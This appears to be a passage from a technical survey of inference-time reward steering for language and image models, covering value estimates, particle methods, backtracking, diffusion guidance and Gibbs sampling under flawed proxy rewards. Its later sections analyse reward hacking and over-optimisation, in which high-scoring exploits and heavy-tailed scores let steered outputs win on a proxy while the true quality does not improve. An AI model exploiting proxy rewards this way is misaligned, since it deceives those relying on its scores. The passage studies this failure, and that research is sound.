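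An ordinary reward model can be applied to unfinished text, but it often ranks partial replies differently from how annotators ranked the full ones. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences, cutting both replies in each pair to the same length. The reply that annotators had preferred scored higher in only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

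These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because even the true *V* would not reach 100%. In the example above, *a* has the higher *V*, but an output that begins with *a* can still end with reward 0. Two replies may also begin with nearly the same words. Still, training a reward model only on complete answers does not train it to predict how a partial answer will end.

Xie and colleagues therefore trained a new model on the shortened pairs. They kept only pairs on which an existing reward model agreed with the ordering, and gave more weight to those on which it was confident. This improved scores given by GPT-4 by 3.6% to 10.3% across dialogue, summarisation and reasoning. But their training fits the odds that one prefix leads to the preferred reply, so exponentiating the new model's score does not necessarily give the mean of exp(β r) that the next-step rule requires.

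### How small errors compound

Sampling can go wrong when a program uses V̂ instead of V in the next-step rule. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, all equally likely. The target is a random string without *c*. V̂ is correct except when the last letter is *a*, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The program then never writes *c*, so every output is valid, but it picks *a* with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

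With ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.524. The effect of this bias grows with the length of the string. We calculate that the total variation distance from the target is 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Using the exact reward at the end corrects only the choice of the last letter. The program cannot revise its earlier choices, so the distribution can still be wrong.

In the other example, V̂ is the true V from one step earlier, so it accounts for every symbol except the latest. The base model and reward are the same as for the 100-symbol text above. V̂ is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, but it is the same for both candidate symbols at every step, so it doesn't affect the choice. The program therefore samples from the base model and produces 50 good symbols on average instead of 73.

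The Bellman error, a different measure that compares V̂ with itself one step later, helps to explain when errors compound. The true V equals its own average over the next token. V̂ has a Bellman error of at most ε if, at every prefix, it equals its own average over the next token to within a factor of 1 + ε. Zhu and Lu (2026) prove in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that the total variation distance is then at most 2mε after m steps. If the Bellman error is zero, V̂ is the exact value function for its own final reward, so errors do not compound.

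An upper bound on the error cannot show that step-by-step sampling fails to reach a given accuracy, but Zhu and Lu also conclude that it fails once ε is too large for this bound to guarantee that accuracy. In the three-letter example, the Bellman error of V̂ is as high as 0.1 if the final reward is exact. The bound for 100 letters is then 20, while the actual distance is 0.19 and can never exceed 1.

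### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the effect of errors in V̂ by working on many drafts at once. Each unfinished draft is called a particle. The program starts with N empty particles and repeats three operations for every token:

1. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix).
3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement, with probability proportional to weight, and continue with those.

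The program tends to copy promising particles and drop poor ones. In the 100-symbol example with a perfect V̂, a particle that has just added a good symbol has weight 1.46, and one that has just added a bad symbol has weight 0.54. If half of the particles are of each kind, these weights are also the average number of copies each particle leaves. At the last token, V̂ is exactly exp(β r), and the program returns one particle drawn in proportion to its weight.

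The weights along a complete draft multiply to exp(β r(x)) divided by V̂ of the empty prefix, because the intermediate values cancel. As N grows, the output therefore converges to p_β for any positive V̂, and errors in V̂ affect only how many particles the program needs. If V̂ is constant until the last token and the program skips resampling when the weights are equal, the method is soft best-of-N. The algorithm also works on the denoising steps of an image model.

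Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error for a finite number of particles:

total variation distance ≤ √(C/N) × (m + Σ √χ²_h).

C is the largest factor by which one token can raise the true V. The sum runs over the steps before the last, and χ²_h is the chi-square divergence, at step h, of the correct prefix distribution from the one that V̂ implies. A variant of the bound allows V̂ to be badly wrong on a few prefixes, which add only their total probability under p_β to the error. The harmful mistake is to underestimate a good prefix, because resampling tends to remove it and the program cannot get it back.

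Zhu and Lu's guarantee uses the Bellman error ε instead. A total variation distance of δ requires at most

N = L⁶ m (1 + ε)^(6(m−1)) / (2δ)

particles, where L is the largest factor by which V̂ can rise or fall in one step. For the 100-symbol example with a perfect V̂ and δ = 0.1, this is about 21,000 particles, while the bound by Golowich and colleagues gives 1.5 million. Selection among whole drafts needs at least 66,000, so at this length the guaranteed saving is modest. At 1,000 symbols, Zhu and Lu's bound rises to 210,000 particles and the minimum for whole drafts to about 10⁴⁸.

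Sequential Monte Carlo needs more than one particle even with a perfect V̂, while the next-step rule needs only one. This is because sequential Monte Carlo extends particles with the unmodified base model and uses V̂ only to choose among them. With N = 1, the single particle always survives, so the output is an ordinary draw from the base model. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with a perfect V̂ the method can need on the order of √m particles. How the required number grows between √m and their upper bound is an open question.

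They propose a variant that avoids this problem. The program picks a random particle, extends it by one token and accepts the result with probability proportional to V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix). It repeats this until the new set has N particles. Each token then follows the next-step rule with V̂ in place of V, regardless of the other particles. The error bound no longer contains the term m, and a single particle gives exact samples if V̂ is perfect.

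### Testing the particle bounds

To test their theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a case where V is known. They gave one small language model two prompts, such as a request for a story and a request for the same story in the style of a news article. They used the model's output distribution under one prompt as the base and its distribution under the other as the target. V is the ratio of the probabilities that the model assigns to the prefix under the two prompts. They distorted V̂ in 50 ways and ran 32 particles for 64 tokens. The further V̂ was from V, the larger the sampling error, as the theory predicts. In a similar test with 2 to 128 particles, sequential Monte Carlo had a smaller error than best-of-N at every particle count.

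The theory predicted accuracy less well on mathematics problems. The experiments used a partial reward model trained for mathematics and returned the highest-scoring of 32 final particles. In 100 runs per problem on the MATH-500 benchmark, this was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. A further experiment on ten problems varied how sharply the partial scores separated strong prefixes from weak ones. Settings that moved V̂ further from V often gave higher accuracy.

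Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions, but also some correct ones. Someone who needs only one correct answer can accept that loss, but it makes the sample match p_β less closely. Good results on mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a method samples accurately.

### Lower bounds for approximate partial rewards

Zhu and Lu also ask whether any algorithm could succeed with a poor V̂. Their oracle model allows an algorithm only to draw a next token from the base model after any prefix and to query V̂ on any prefix. The algorithm may return an output only if it has sampled from every prefix of that output, so it cannot guess. Zhu and Lu require its output distribution to be within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target on every possible input.

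If V̂ is only required to change by at most a factor L > 1 per step, any such algorithm needs on the order of L^(2m/3) operations in the worst case. If the Bellman error is also at most ε, the bound becomes (1 + ε)^(2m/3). The proof puts more than half of the target's probability on outputs hidden in one of B^(2m/3) places, where B is the number of possible next tokens. An algorithm can search at most one place per operation, so it will probably miss the right one unless the number of operations is comparably large.

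With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is about 600 operations for 100 steps and 4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000. The exponential growth disappears if the Bellman error is at most about 1/m. The factor (1 + ε)^(6(m−1)) in the particle bound is then at most e⁶, or about 400, and the total computation for sequential Monte Carlo is of the order of L⁶m²/δ. This is polynomial in the length, although a factor of 400 is not negligible. Longer texts also require greater accuracy, with an error of about 0.1% per step for 1,000 steps.

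These are worst-case results, and a real reward may be much easier to work with than one built to hide the good outputs.

Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound for methods that decide which particles to keep without using later scores. Even if V̂ is always within a constant factor of V, such methods need more than log m/(4 log log m) particles for sufficiently large m. The number of particles must therefore grow with the length of the text, but the bound is too small to matter in practice. It is below 1 for a text of 1,000 tokens and reaches 2 only at about 200 billion tokens.

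### Backtracking

A program can use later scores if it is able to delete tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues call their algorithm for this VGB, which generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. It starts from an empty prefix and repeats the following step a set number of times:

1. With probability 1/2, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, delete the last token or add a new one. Deletion has weight V̂(prefix), and adding the token a has weight p(a | prefix) V̂(prefix + a). Choose among these moves in proportion to their weights.

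From a complete output, the only possible move is a deletion. If the program ends on an unfinished prefix, it starts again.

In the long run, this walk visits complete outputs in exactly the Gibbs proportions. Suppose each prefix is linked to its extensions, and the link to prefix + a has strength p(prefix + a) V̂(prefix + a). The walk chooses among the links at its current prefix in proportion to their strengths. By a standard result, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total strength of its links. A complete output x has only one link, and its strength is p(x) exp(β r(x)) because V̂ is exact there. Errors in V̂ at unfinished prefixes therefore don't affect the proportions of complete outputs.

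In the example with the delayed V̂, deletion helps because V̂ reflects a symbol only one step after the walk adds it, too late to guide the choice. When the walk moves, it deletes a bad symbol with probability 0.65 and a good one with probability 0.41, so bad symbols are less likely to remain.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the walk converges quickly if V̂ is within a factor κ of V at every prefix and the final reward is exact. Getting within distance δ of the target distribution then takes on the order of κ⁴m² log(1/δ) steps, ignoring other logarithmic factors. The walk ends on a complete output with probability at least 1/(8κm), so the program may need on the order of m restarts, or m³ steps in total. For 100 tokens that is a million steps, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for ordinary generation. A modified walk that spends longer at complete outputs would reduce the total to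 the order of m².

The result is compatible with Zhu and Lu's exponential lower bound because the two concern different kinds of error. A Bellman error of ε at every step can accumulate until V̂ is wrong by a factor of (1 + ε)^m. A fixed κ rules out this growth, and so does a Bellman error of 1/m, which keeps V̂ within a factor of e (about 2.7) of V. An algorithm can therefore tolerate a V̂ that is wrong by a factor of two everywhere, as long as that factor does not grow with length.

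A learned V̂ may be accurate on average but badly wrong on some prefixes. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that does not need the exact final reward. If V̂/V and V/V̂ both average at most κ over prefixes from p_β, then all but a fraction δ of outputs from p_β have at least δ/(48mκ²) times their correct probability. With m = 100, κ = 1.5 and δ = 0.1, an output could still be about 100,000 times too rare. The number of steps grows as m⁵/δ⁴, so the guarantee shows little more than that the growth is not exponential.

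Zhu and Lu correct the next-step rule without deleting tokens. Their program writes a whole draft, choosing each token from a batch of candidates with probability proportional to V̂. It records how much these choices favoured the draft and uses that record to calculate the probability of accepting it, as in a Metropolis chain. For a text of m tokens and a Bellman error of order 1/m, their guarantee requires of the order of m² candidates per token, which for 100 tokens is 10,000 before constants. The total computation therefore grows as m³ but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, whereas for sequential Monte Carlo it grows with 1/δ itself. The chain therefore takes less computation than sequential Monte Carlo when high accuracy is needed, but more when the text is long.

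The experiments with backtracking are small. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a V̂ for the three-letter task, and VGB came closer to the target than the next-step rule with the same V̂. Its advantage was larger for longer strings. They also asked a language model with half a billion parameters to write test cases for a Python function. Across 1,000 valid test cases, the error in the distribution of lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for the next-step rule, while the variety of the test cases and the types of object in them hardly differed between the two methods. To save time, their program stopped at the first complete output instead of after a set number of steps, so the experiments do not test the version that their theorems cover. They acknowledge that stopping this way can bias the distribution.

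## Reward guidance in diffusion and flow models

An image generator works on a grid of numbers instead of a string of tokens, and a small shift in those numbers changes the final image slightly. Guidance adds a shift towards higher reward at every step of generation. If the shifts were exactly right, a single run would produce a sample from the Gibbs distribution p_β, with no drafts to discard. Programs have to estimate the shifts, and the usual estimates are too large.

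### From noise to an image

In a flow model, time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image):

1. Draw Gaussian noise x.
2. Use the network to compute m, the mean of all the final images that x could still become.
3. Move x towards m with velocity (m − x)/(1 − t) for a short time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until t = 1.

With steps of length 0.1, the program moves a tenth of the way to m at the start, a fifth of the way at t = 0.5, and all the way in the last step. Early predictions are blurry because m averages many different images. A diffusion model takes similar steps but also adds fresh noise each time.

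### The exact guidance term

Let h_t(x) be the mean of exp(β r) over the final images the base model might produce from the current state x. This is the value V from step-by-step sampling, applied to an unfinished image, so the exact next-step rule still holds. The rule multiplies the base model's probability of each next state by the ratio of h at that state to h at the current state.

A diffusion step draws the next state from a Gaussian. Over a short step, log h_t is nearly a straight line, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line moves its centre without changing its width. The size of the move is the variance of the step's noise times the slope of the line. Exact guidance therefore adds a multiple of

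∇ log h_t(x) = ∇ log E[exp(β r(final image)) | current state x],

where the gradient ∇ gives the rate of change for each number in x. A flow model adds σ_t²/2 times this gradient to its velocity, where σ_t is the noise level of the matching diffusion process.

Guidance with the exact gradient reaches p_β only if the starting noise and the final image are independent in the diffusion process. Otherwise, some starting points lead to better images than others, and the program would need to draw the better starting points more often. The "memoryless" schedule σ_t² = 2(1 − t)/t ensures independence, but it is infinite at t = 0, so practical programs use other schedules. In *Are we really tilting?*, Sanjit Dandapanthula and Nicholas Boffi prove for Gaussian base models that guidance is too weak with these other schedules.

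### Shortcuts for the expectation

Computing h_t exactly would require considering every possible final image. One shortcut replaces these with a single predicted image m and uses the gradient of β r(m). *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) points out that this prediction is least accurate early in sampling, when the image is noisiest. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) traces one version of this shortcut, Diffusion Posterior Sampling, to tasks such as sharpening blurred photographs.

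Another shortcut draws k possible final images from the current state and averages exp(β r) over them. Papers call these images particles, but we call them lookaheads because the particles in sequential Monte Carlo are unfinished outputs. Each lookahead needs extra computation, so k is usually small. A third shortcut follows the unguided flow from x to its end and uses the gradient of the reward there.

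*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) lists further approaches, including training a separate value function for each model and searching for better starting noise.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the base model samples a single number x from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is −(x − 4)²/2, which is highest at x = 4, and β = 1. Multiplying exp(−x²/2) from the base model by exp(−(x − 4)²/2) from the reward gives a function proportional to exp(−(x − 2)²). The Gibbs distribution is N(2, 1/2), whose mean is halfway between the base model's mean and the point of highest reward.

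At time t, the final value given the current state is Gaussian with mean m and variance

v = (1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²).

Let m′ be the rate at which m changes with x. Averaging exp(β r) over this Gaussian and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the exact guidance term, β(4 − m)m′/(1 + βv). With one lookahead, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the mean guidance term is β(4 − m)m′.

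One lookahead therefore makes the push 1 + βv times as strong as the exact push. This factor is 2 at the start, 1.5 halfway and 1 at the end. The exact push is weaker early on because the final value is still uncertain and later steps can also raise the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that drawing a new lookahead at every step cancels the random errors as the steps get smaller, but doesn't remove the excess push. In this example, the shortcut that uses only m has the same guidance term and therefore the same error.

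Their closed formulas give the final distributions under the memoryless schedule. We calculated the last two columns from them:

| Method | Mean | Variance | Mean proxy reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | −8.5 | 0 |
| Exact guidance (Gibbs) | 2 | 0.50 | −2.25 | 2.1 |
| One lookahead | 2.90 | 0.37 | −0.79 | 4.4 |
| Gradient at the end of the unguided flow | 3.17 | 0.04 | −0.37 | 6.1 |

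Both shortcuts reach a higher proxy reward than the Gibbs distribution, but they move much further from the base model. With one lookahead, the KL divergence is about twice what β = 1 should produce. A developer who chooses a moderate β for safety may therefore get much stronger steering than intended.

At β = 4, the Gibbs distribution is N(3.2, 0.2), while one lookahead gives N(5.12, 0.02). The lookahead outputs now overshoot 4, where the reward is highest, and their mean proxy reward is −0.64, compared with −0.42 for the Gibbs distribution.

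Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but their Gaussian analysis has no true reward separate from r. They prove that the outputs are more concentrated than p_β. Whether this lowers the true reward depends on how the proxy r differs from it.

### More lookaheads

The estimate becomes exact as k tends to infinity, but Dandapanthula and Boffi argue that it improves very slowly. They prove that increasing the number of lookaheads from one to k moves each final output by at most a constant times √(log k), and conclude that removing the bias takes exponentially many lookaheads.

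When the bias is small, the theorem is weaker than this conclusion suggests. We calculate from the proof that the limit in the one-dimensional example is at least 1.27 for k = 8, while the mean is wrong by only 0.90, so the theorem doesn't rule out that eight lookaheads would correct the mean.

Their simulations are more direct evidence. In one, the base model is a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 0.5 in each direction, and the reward is highest at a point 2.5 from its centre. With their reward and guidance strength, exact guidance should give a mean of 1.88 in that direction and a variance of 0.125. The formulas for one lookahead give a mean of 3.07 and a variance of 0.025. The 200 simulated samples were too concentrated, as predicted, and increasing k did not help.

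### A damped reward schedule

Since the one-lookahead push is too strong by a known factor, a program can divide by that factor. For the reward in the one-dimensional example, this means replacing β with

β_t = β / (1 + βv).

At β = 1, the damped strength starts at 0.5, reaches 0.67 halfway and ends at 1. The damping makes the mean guidance term exact when the reward is quadratic and the base model is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and it requires no extra computation. For a real image model, Dandapanthula and Boffi treat the base model's standard deviation σ as a tunable setting, where σ = 0 means no damping.

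They note that a smaller constant β cannot reproduce the Gibbs distribution exactly, though it can come close in one dimension. We calculated that one lookahead with β = 0.61 gives N(2, 0.54) when the target is N(2, 0.5). For the target at β = 4, N(3.2, 0.2), a constant β of 1.16 gives the right mean but a variance of 0.31. Damping is therefore more useful when steering is strong.

### Choosing between modes

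Many distributions have several modes, or clusters of similar outputs. Pictures of a diner, for instance, may form one cluster with a readable sign and another without. The exact guidance term accounts for distant modes because h_t averages over every final image the base model could reach. A lookahead usually lands in the same mode as the current state, so its gradient contains no information about a better mode elsewhere.

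Dandapanthula and Boffi illustrate this with two equally likely modes, one on each side of zero. The reward is 0 on the right and −R on the left, so the Gibbs distribution gives the right side probability 1/(1 + exp(−βR)), which is 0.993 at βR = 5. But the reward is flat on both sides, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and guidance has no effect, however many lookaheads the program uses. In simulation, the right side's probability was 0.502.

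They recommend running n guided generations and keeping the one with the highest score. In this example, that picks the right side with probability 1 − 2^(−n), and the simulations gave 0.931 for n = 4 and 0.996 for n = 8. But this probability doesn't depend on β. At βR = 1, the Gibbs distribution gives the right side probability 0.73, while best-of-4 gives it 0.94. Best-of-n can therefore correct the failure to choose between modes, but if n is too large, it maximises the score again. Soft best-of-N would give the correct probabilities in this example as N grows, because the unguided and guided outputs have the same distribution.

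The flat reward is an extreme case. With a smooth reward centred near the right-hand mode, guidance did move more samples there.

A checkerboard experiment shows both problems. The base model draws points evenly from 18 squares, and the reward is a smooth bump around one location. Dandapanthula and Boffi obtained exact samples from the Gibbs distribution by rejection sampling. With 5,000 points per method, the total variance was 0.46 for the exact samples, 1.93 for guidance with one lookahead and 1.40 for guidance with eight. Guidance left the points too spread out because it couldn't move them out of distant squares. Combining damping with best-of-n brought the samples much closer to the Gibbs distribution.

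### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested guidance on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter text-to-image model. One reward was the brightness of a circle in the top right corner minus the brightness elsewhere. Undamped guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder named in the prompt, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, undamped guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance kept the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue.

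They generated four images per condition and selected σ separately for different prompts, so the results are illustrations more than measurements. Most of the damped runs also used weaker guidance overall. For a nominal strength of 100 and σ = 0.1, their formula gives an actual strength of 33 at the start and 34 halfway. The undamped comparisons mostly used 100 or 50, so the lower strength might explain part of the improvement, though not for a picture of a market, where the damped strength started at 67 and the undamped strength was 50.

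Another experiment asked for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward came from a vision-language model, which estimated the probability that the word was clearly readable:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, one lookahead | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, eight lookaheads | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

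Guidance with one lookahead lowered the score it was meant to raise, which is poor optimisation rather than over-optimisation. When the best of 16 images is chosen, the four methods' scores are within 0.013 of each other, which is less than the uncertainty for damped guidance alone. For this prompt, choosing the best of 16 images from the base model worked about as well as any form of guidance and needed no gradients.

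### The same target with different samplers

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) divides most inference-time methods for image models into those that try to sample from the Gibbs distribution p_β and those that search for its most probable output. In the one-dimensional example, such a search would always return 2. According to the same paper, searching over an image's pixels can raise the reward through meaningless noise.

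Accurate sampling can also be computationally infeasible. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite a proof by Ankur Moitra, Andrej Risteski and Dhruv Rohatgi that it is NP-hard in general, even for certain quadratic rewards.

Kim and colleagues combine guidance with sequential Monte Carlo in Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS). Each particle is an unfinished image. DAS predicts the final image for each particle and shifts the particle's next denoising step by the gradient of the reward. The particle's weight then corrects for this shift and accounts for the change in predicted reward.

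The method multiplies β by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during generation, which is called tempering. According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, the shifted step comes from the earlier Twisted Diffusion Sampler, and tempering reduces the bias from poor predictions at high noise. The damped schedule also weakens early guidance, but it has no weights to correct any remaining error.

Under regularity conditions, Kim and colleagues prove that averages over the particles converge to the corresponding averages under p_β as the number of particles tends to infinity. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) relies on the same guarantee for a method that steers away from unwanted outputs. Kim and colleagues also show that, for large numbers of particles, tempering never increases an upper bound on the sampling variance, but this does not prove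 that the variance itself falls.

Their experiments used far fewer particles than such limits assume. With the image model Stable Diffusion v1.5 and an aesthetic score as the reward, the untempered sampler over-optimised even with 32 particles. Its images scored poorly on ImageReward, a model of human preferences that the sampler did not use. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles achieved high scores on both the aesthetic reward and ImageReward. The tempered and untempered samplers have the same limit, p_β, so the difference came from how well they approximated it with few particles.

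Kim and colleagues also compared DAS with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the image model. Each method could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times and had to learn an approximation of it from the results. The table shows the versions that use a linear approximation. HPSv2 is another model of human preferences, and the last column shows how different the images look from each other.

| Method | Aesthetic score (optimised) | HPSv2 (not optimised) | ImageReward (not optimised) | Diversity |
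|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

The aesthetic scores are nearly equal, but DAS does much better on ImageReward. In theory, SEIKO should also sample from a Gibbs-type distribution, but its fine-tuning only approximates this. The comparison is therefore further evidence that accurate sampling matters when the target stays the same. However, both unseen rewards are learned models of human preference, so they may miss some of the same faults as the aesthetic score.

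Resampling can't recover a mode that none of the particles has reached. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) addresses this by using parallel tempering to choose better starting noise. Parallel tempering runs several Markov chains at different temperatures and swaps their states, so a chain stuck in one mode can move to another. On prompts that specify a layout or a number of objects, the method gave better results than earlier particle methods.

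### Learning the guidance term

A program can learn h_t in advance instead of estimating it again at every step. Oertell and colleagues train a small classifier that takes an unfinished image and predicts the distribution of its final reward. The classifier outputs one probability for each bin of reward values. Averaging exp(β r) over the bins with these probabilities gives an estimate of h_t, and the gradient of that estimate provides the guidance. Because the average covers every bin, an accurate classifier avoids the bias from using a few lookaheads.

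To keep the classifier accurate on steered samples, their algorithm, SLCD, collects its training data in rounds:

1. Generate with the current guidance up to a random time t, and save the unfinished image.
2. Finish the image with the unguided base model and query its reward.
3. Add the unfinished image, t and the reward to all the data from earlier rounds, and retrain the classifier.

Step 2 uses the unguided model because h_t is a mean over the base model's completions. The procedure follows DAgger, an algorithm for imitating an expert, which also collects data in the situations the learner itself encounters.

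Oertell and colleagues prove that, for continuous diffusion models, the guided distribution converges to p_β in KL divergence if training has no regret. No regret means that the average prediction loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single classifier chosen in hindsight. That classifier must also be accurate, so the difficulty moves from sampling to prediction.

In experiments, SLCD's images stayed closer to the base model's than other methods' images did at the same reward, and generation took nearly the same time as without guidance.

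Rare rewards remain difficult to learn because, as with estimates of Z, the data may contain none of the few completions that account for most of h_t.

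## Whether Gibbs sampling helps when the reward is wrong

The Gibbs distribution p_β depends on the proxy reward, so even a perfect sampler reproduces the proxy's mistakes. The case for Gibbs sampling as protection against over-optimisation rests on four premises:

1. The errors in the proxy reward are moderate.
2. Outputs that exploit those errors are rare under the base model.
3. Developers can find a good value of β.
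4. The base model that anchors the distribution stays the same.

### Errors with a known limit

Let r* be the true reward, and suppose r differs from it by at most δ on every output. Replacing r* with r changes each numerator p(x) exp(β r*(x)) by a factor of at most exp(βδ). The normalising constant Z is the sum of these numerators, so it changes by at most the same factor. The probability of any output therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2βδ), which is 1.22 for β = 1 and δ = 0.1.

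Maximisation is less stable than Gibbs sampling when the reward is slightly wrong. Suppose two equally likely outputs have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.31, and proxy rewards of 0.40 and 0.41. Both proxy rewards are within 0.1 of the truth, but a maximiser returns the first output under the true reward and the second under the proxy. Gibbs sampling at β = 1 returns the first output with probability 0.547 under the true reward and 0.498 under the proxy.

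Even so, the maximiser can lose at most 2δ in true reward, because each of the two scores it compares can be wrong by at most δ. Here it loses 0.19. Gibbs sampling loses only about 0.01 compared with using the true reward at the same β, but at that β even the true reward would barely improve on the base model, whose mean true reward is 0.405, the same as Gibbs sampling achieves here.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, prove a sharper result. The KL divergence between the two Gibbs distributions, in either direction, is at most 2βδ and also at most

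½ β² exp(βδ) × the mean squared error of the reward.

The loss in the objective J is the divergence divided by β, where J is the mean true reward minus the KL penalty. In the example, the bound on this loss is 0.0055 and the actual loss is 0.0050. When βδ is small, halving the errors cuts the bound to about a quarter, whereas the maximiser's worst-case loss only halves.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh use this result to study a program that learns the reward as it samples. At a fixed β, its total loss over T rounds grows only with log T under standard assumptions, compared with roughly √T for a program that learns to maximise the reward. But their program receives a noisy measurement of the true reward for every output it generates, while a developer with a fixed proxy has no such measurements to correct it.

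### Errors that are small only on average

The bound averages the squared error over one of the two Gibbs distributions. Developers usually test a reward model on ordinary outputs, where its errors may be much smaller.

In an earlier example, one output in a million had reward 20 and the rest had reward 0. Suppose the 20 is a mistake and that output is also worth 0. The reward's mean squared error under the base model is then 0.0004, which would be an excellent result on any ordinary test. Under p_β at β = 1, the mean squared error is 399, because the wrongly scored output makes up 99.8% of the distribution.

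Limiting the KL divergence from the base model restricts this growth. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if all errors lie in an interval of width W, steering can change the mean error by at most W√(KL/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2). The bound on the mean error holds for any steering method, so it is a reason to keep the divergence small but not to prefer the Gibbs distribution.

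### How far exploits outscore good outputs

Whether Gibbs sampling beats best-of-N depends on the size of the errors. We can see this in a base model with three kinds of output. Half are failures with score 0, 49% are good outputs with score 1, and 1% are exploits, which are worthless but score higher than the good outputs. The table shows the largest share of good outputs that each method can reach with its best setting, by our own calculation:

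| Score of the exploits | Best-of-N | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 92.6% (N = 6) | 97.8% (β = 8.4) |
| 2 | 92.6% (N = 6) | 77.6% (β = 2.0) |

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so its result is the same in both rows. Gibbs sampling multiplies the odds of an exploit against a good output by exp(β × the difference in score). With a difference of 0.01, this factor stays close to 1 even when β is large enough to remove nearly all the failures. With a difference of 1, any β that removes the failures also makes exploits common. The two methods perform equally well when exploits outscore good outputs by about 0.28.

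Gibbs sampling therefore protects well against exploits that barely outscore good outputs, but best-of-N with a small batch works better against rare exploits with very high scores.

### Regret bounds for soft best-of-N

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the regret of soft best-of-N, which is the gap between its mean true reward and the highest possible true reward. For rewards between 0 and R,

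regret ≤ √ε_β (√C + √C*) + 2R √(½ log(1 + (C − 1)/N)) + (log C*)/β.

C is one divided by the base model's probability of producing an output with the highest proxy reward, and C* is the same quantity for the true reward. Both measure coverage and are large when the base model rarely produces the top outputs. The error term is

ε_β = (1/β) log E[exp(β (r − r*)²)],

where the mean is under the base model. It rises from the mean squared error at β = 0 towards the largest squared error as β grows.

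The first term of the bound accounts for the error in the reward, the second for the finite batch, and the third for not maximising. For best-of-N, the third term disappears, but the first contains the largest squared error. A moderate β can therefore give a smaller bound than best-of-N when a few outputs have very large errors.

However, a method with a lower upper bound on its regret doesn't necessarily have lower regret. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the three-output example with exploits at 1.01, the bound's first term is at least 1.15, although no method can have a regret above 1. At β = 8.4, exact Gibbs sampling has a regret of 0.02.

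Aminian and colleagues also make a mistake when comparing soft best-of-N with best-of-N. They assume that β(ε_∞ − ε_β) returns to zero as β grows, and conclude that it peaks at some intermediate β. With finitely many outputs, it rises steadily towards log(1/p), where p is the base probability of the largest error. Soft best-of-N can still have a smaller bound than best-of-N, but this argument doesn't show which β is best.

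They also tested the language model Olmo-2 1B on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, using another language model's verdict as the true reward. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced the fall. Quality did not fall at large N when the reward model was stronger.

### Heavy-tailed scores

The second premise is that exploits are rare under the base model. Exploits with higher scores must be rarer. The score distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. The mean of exp(β r) is then infinite for every positive β, so p_β does not exist, however weak the steering.

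Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty does not help in this situation. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, they construct another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first, by making extremely high scores slightly more common.

Suppose the base model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so their mean is 1.5. Scores above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. If a steered model produces outputs with such scores once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves like the base model, its mean score is 16.5, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0003. Almost all its outputs are like the base model's, so users would notice no improvement.

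Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the proxy reward rises without limit but the true reward ends up no better than the base model's. Their proof assumes that the true reward has a light tail. It shows that a model that fails this way exists and scores well on the penalised objective, but they acknowledge that training might find a different model.

Soft best-of-N still returns an output when p_β does not exist. But when the scores have heavy tails, the gap between the two highest scores in a batch tends to widen as N increases. For any positive β, soft best-of-N therefore approaches best-of-N and stops protecting against over-optimisation.

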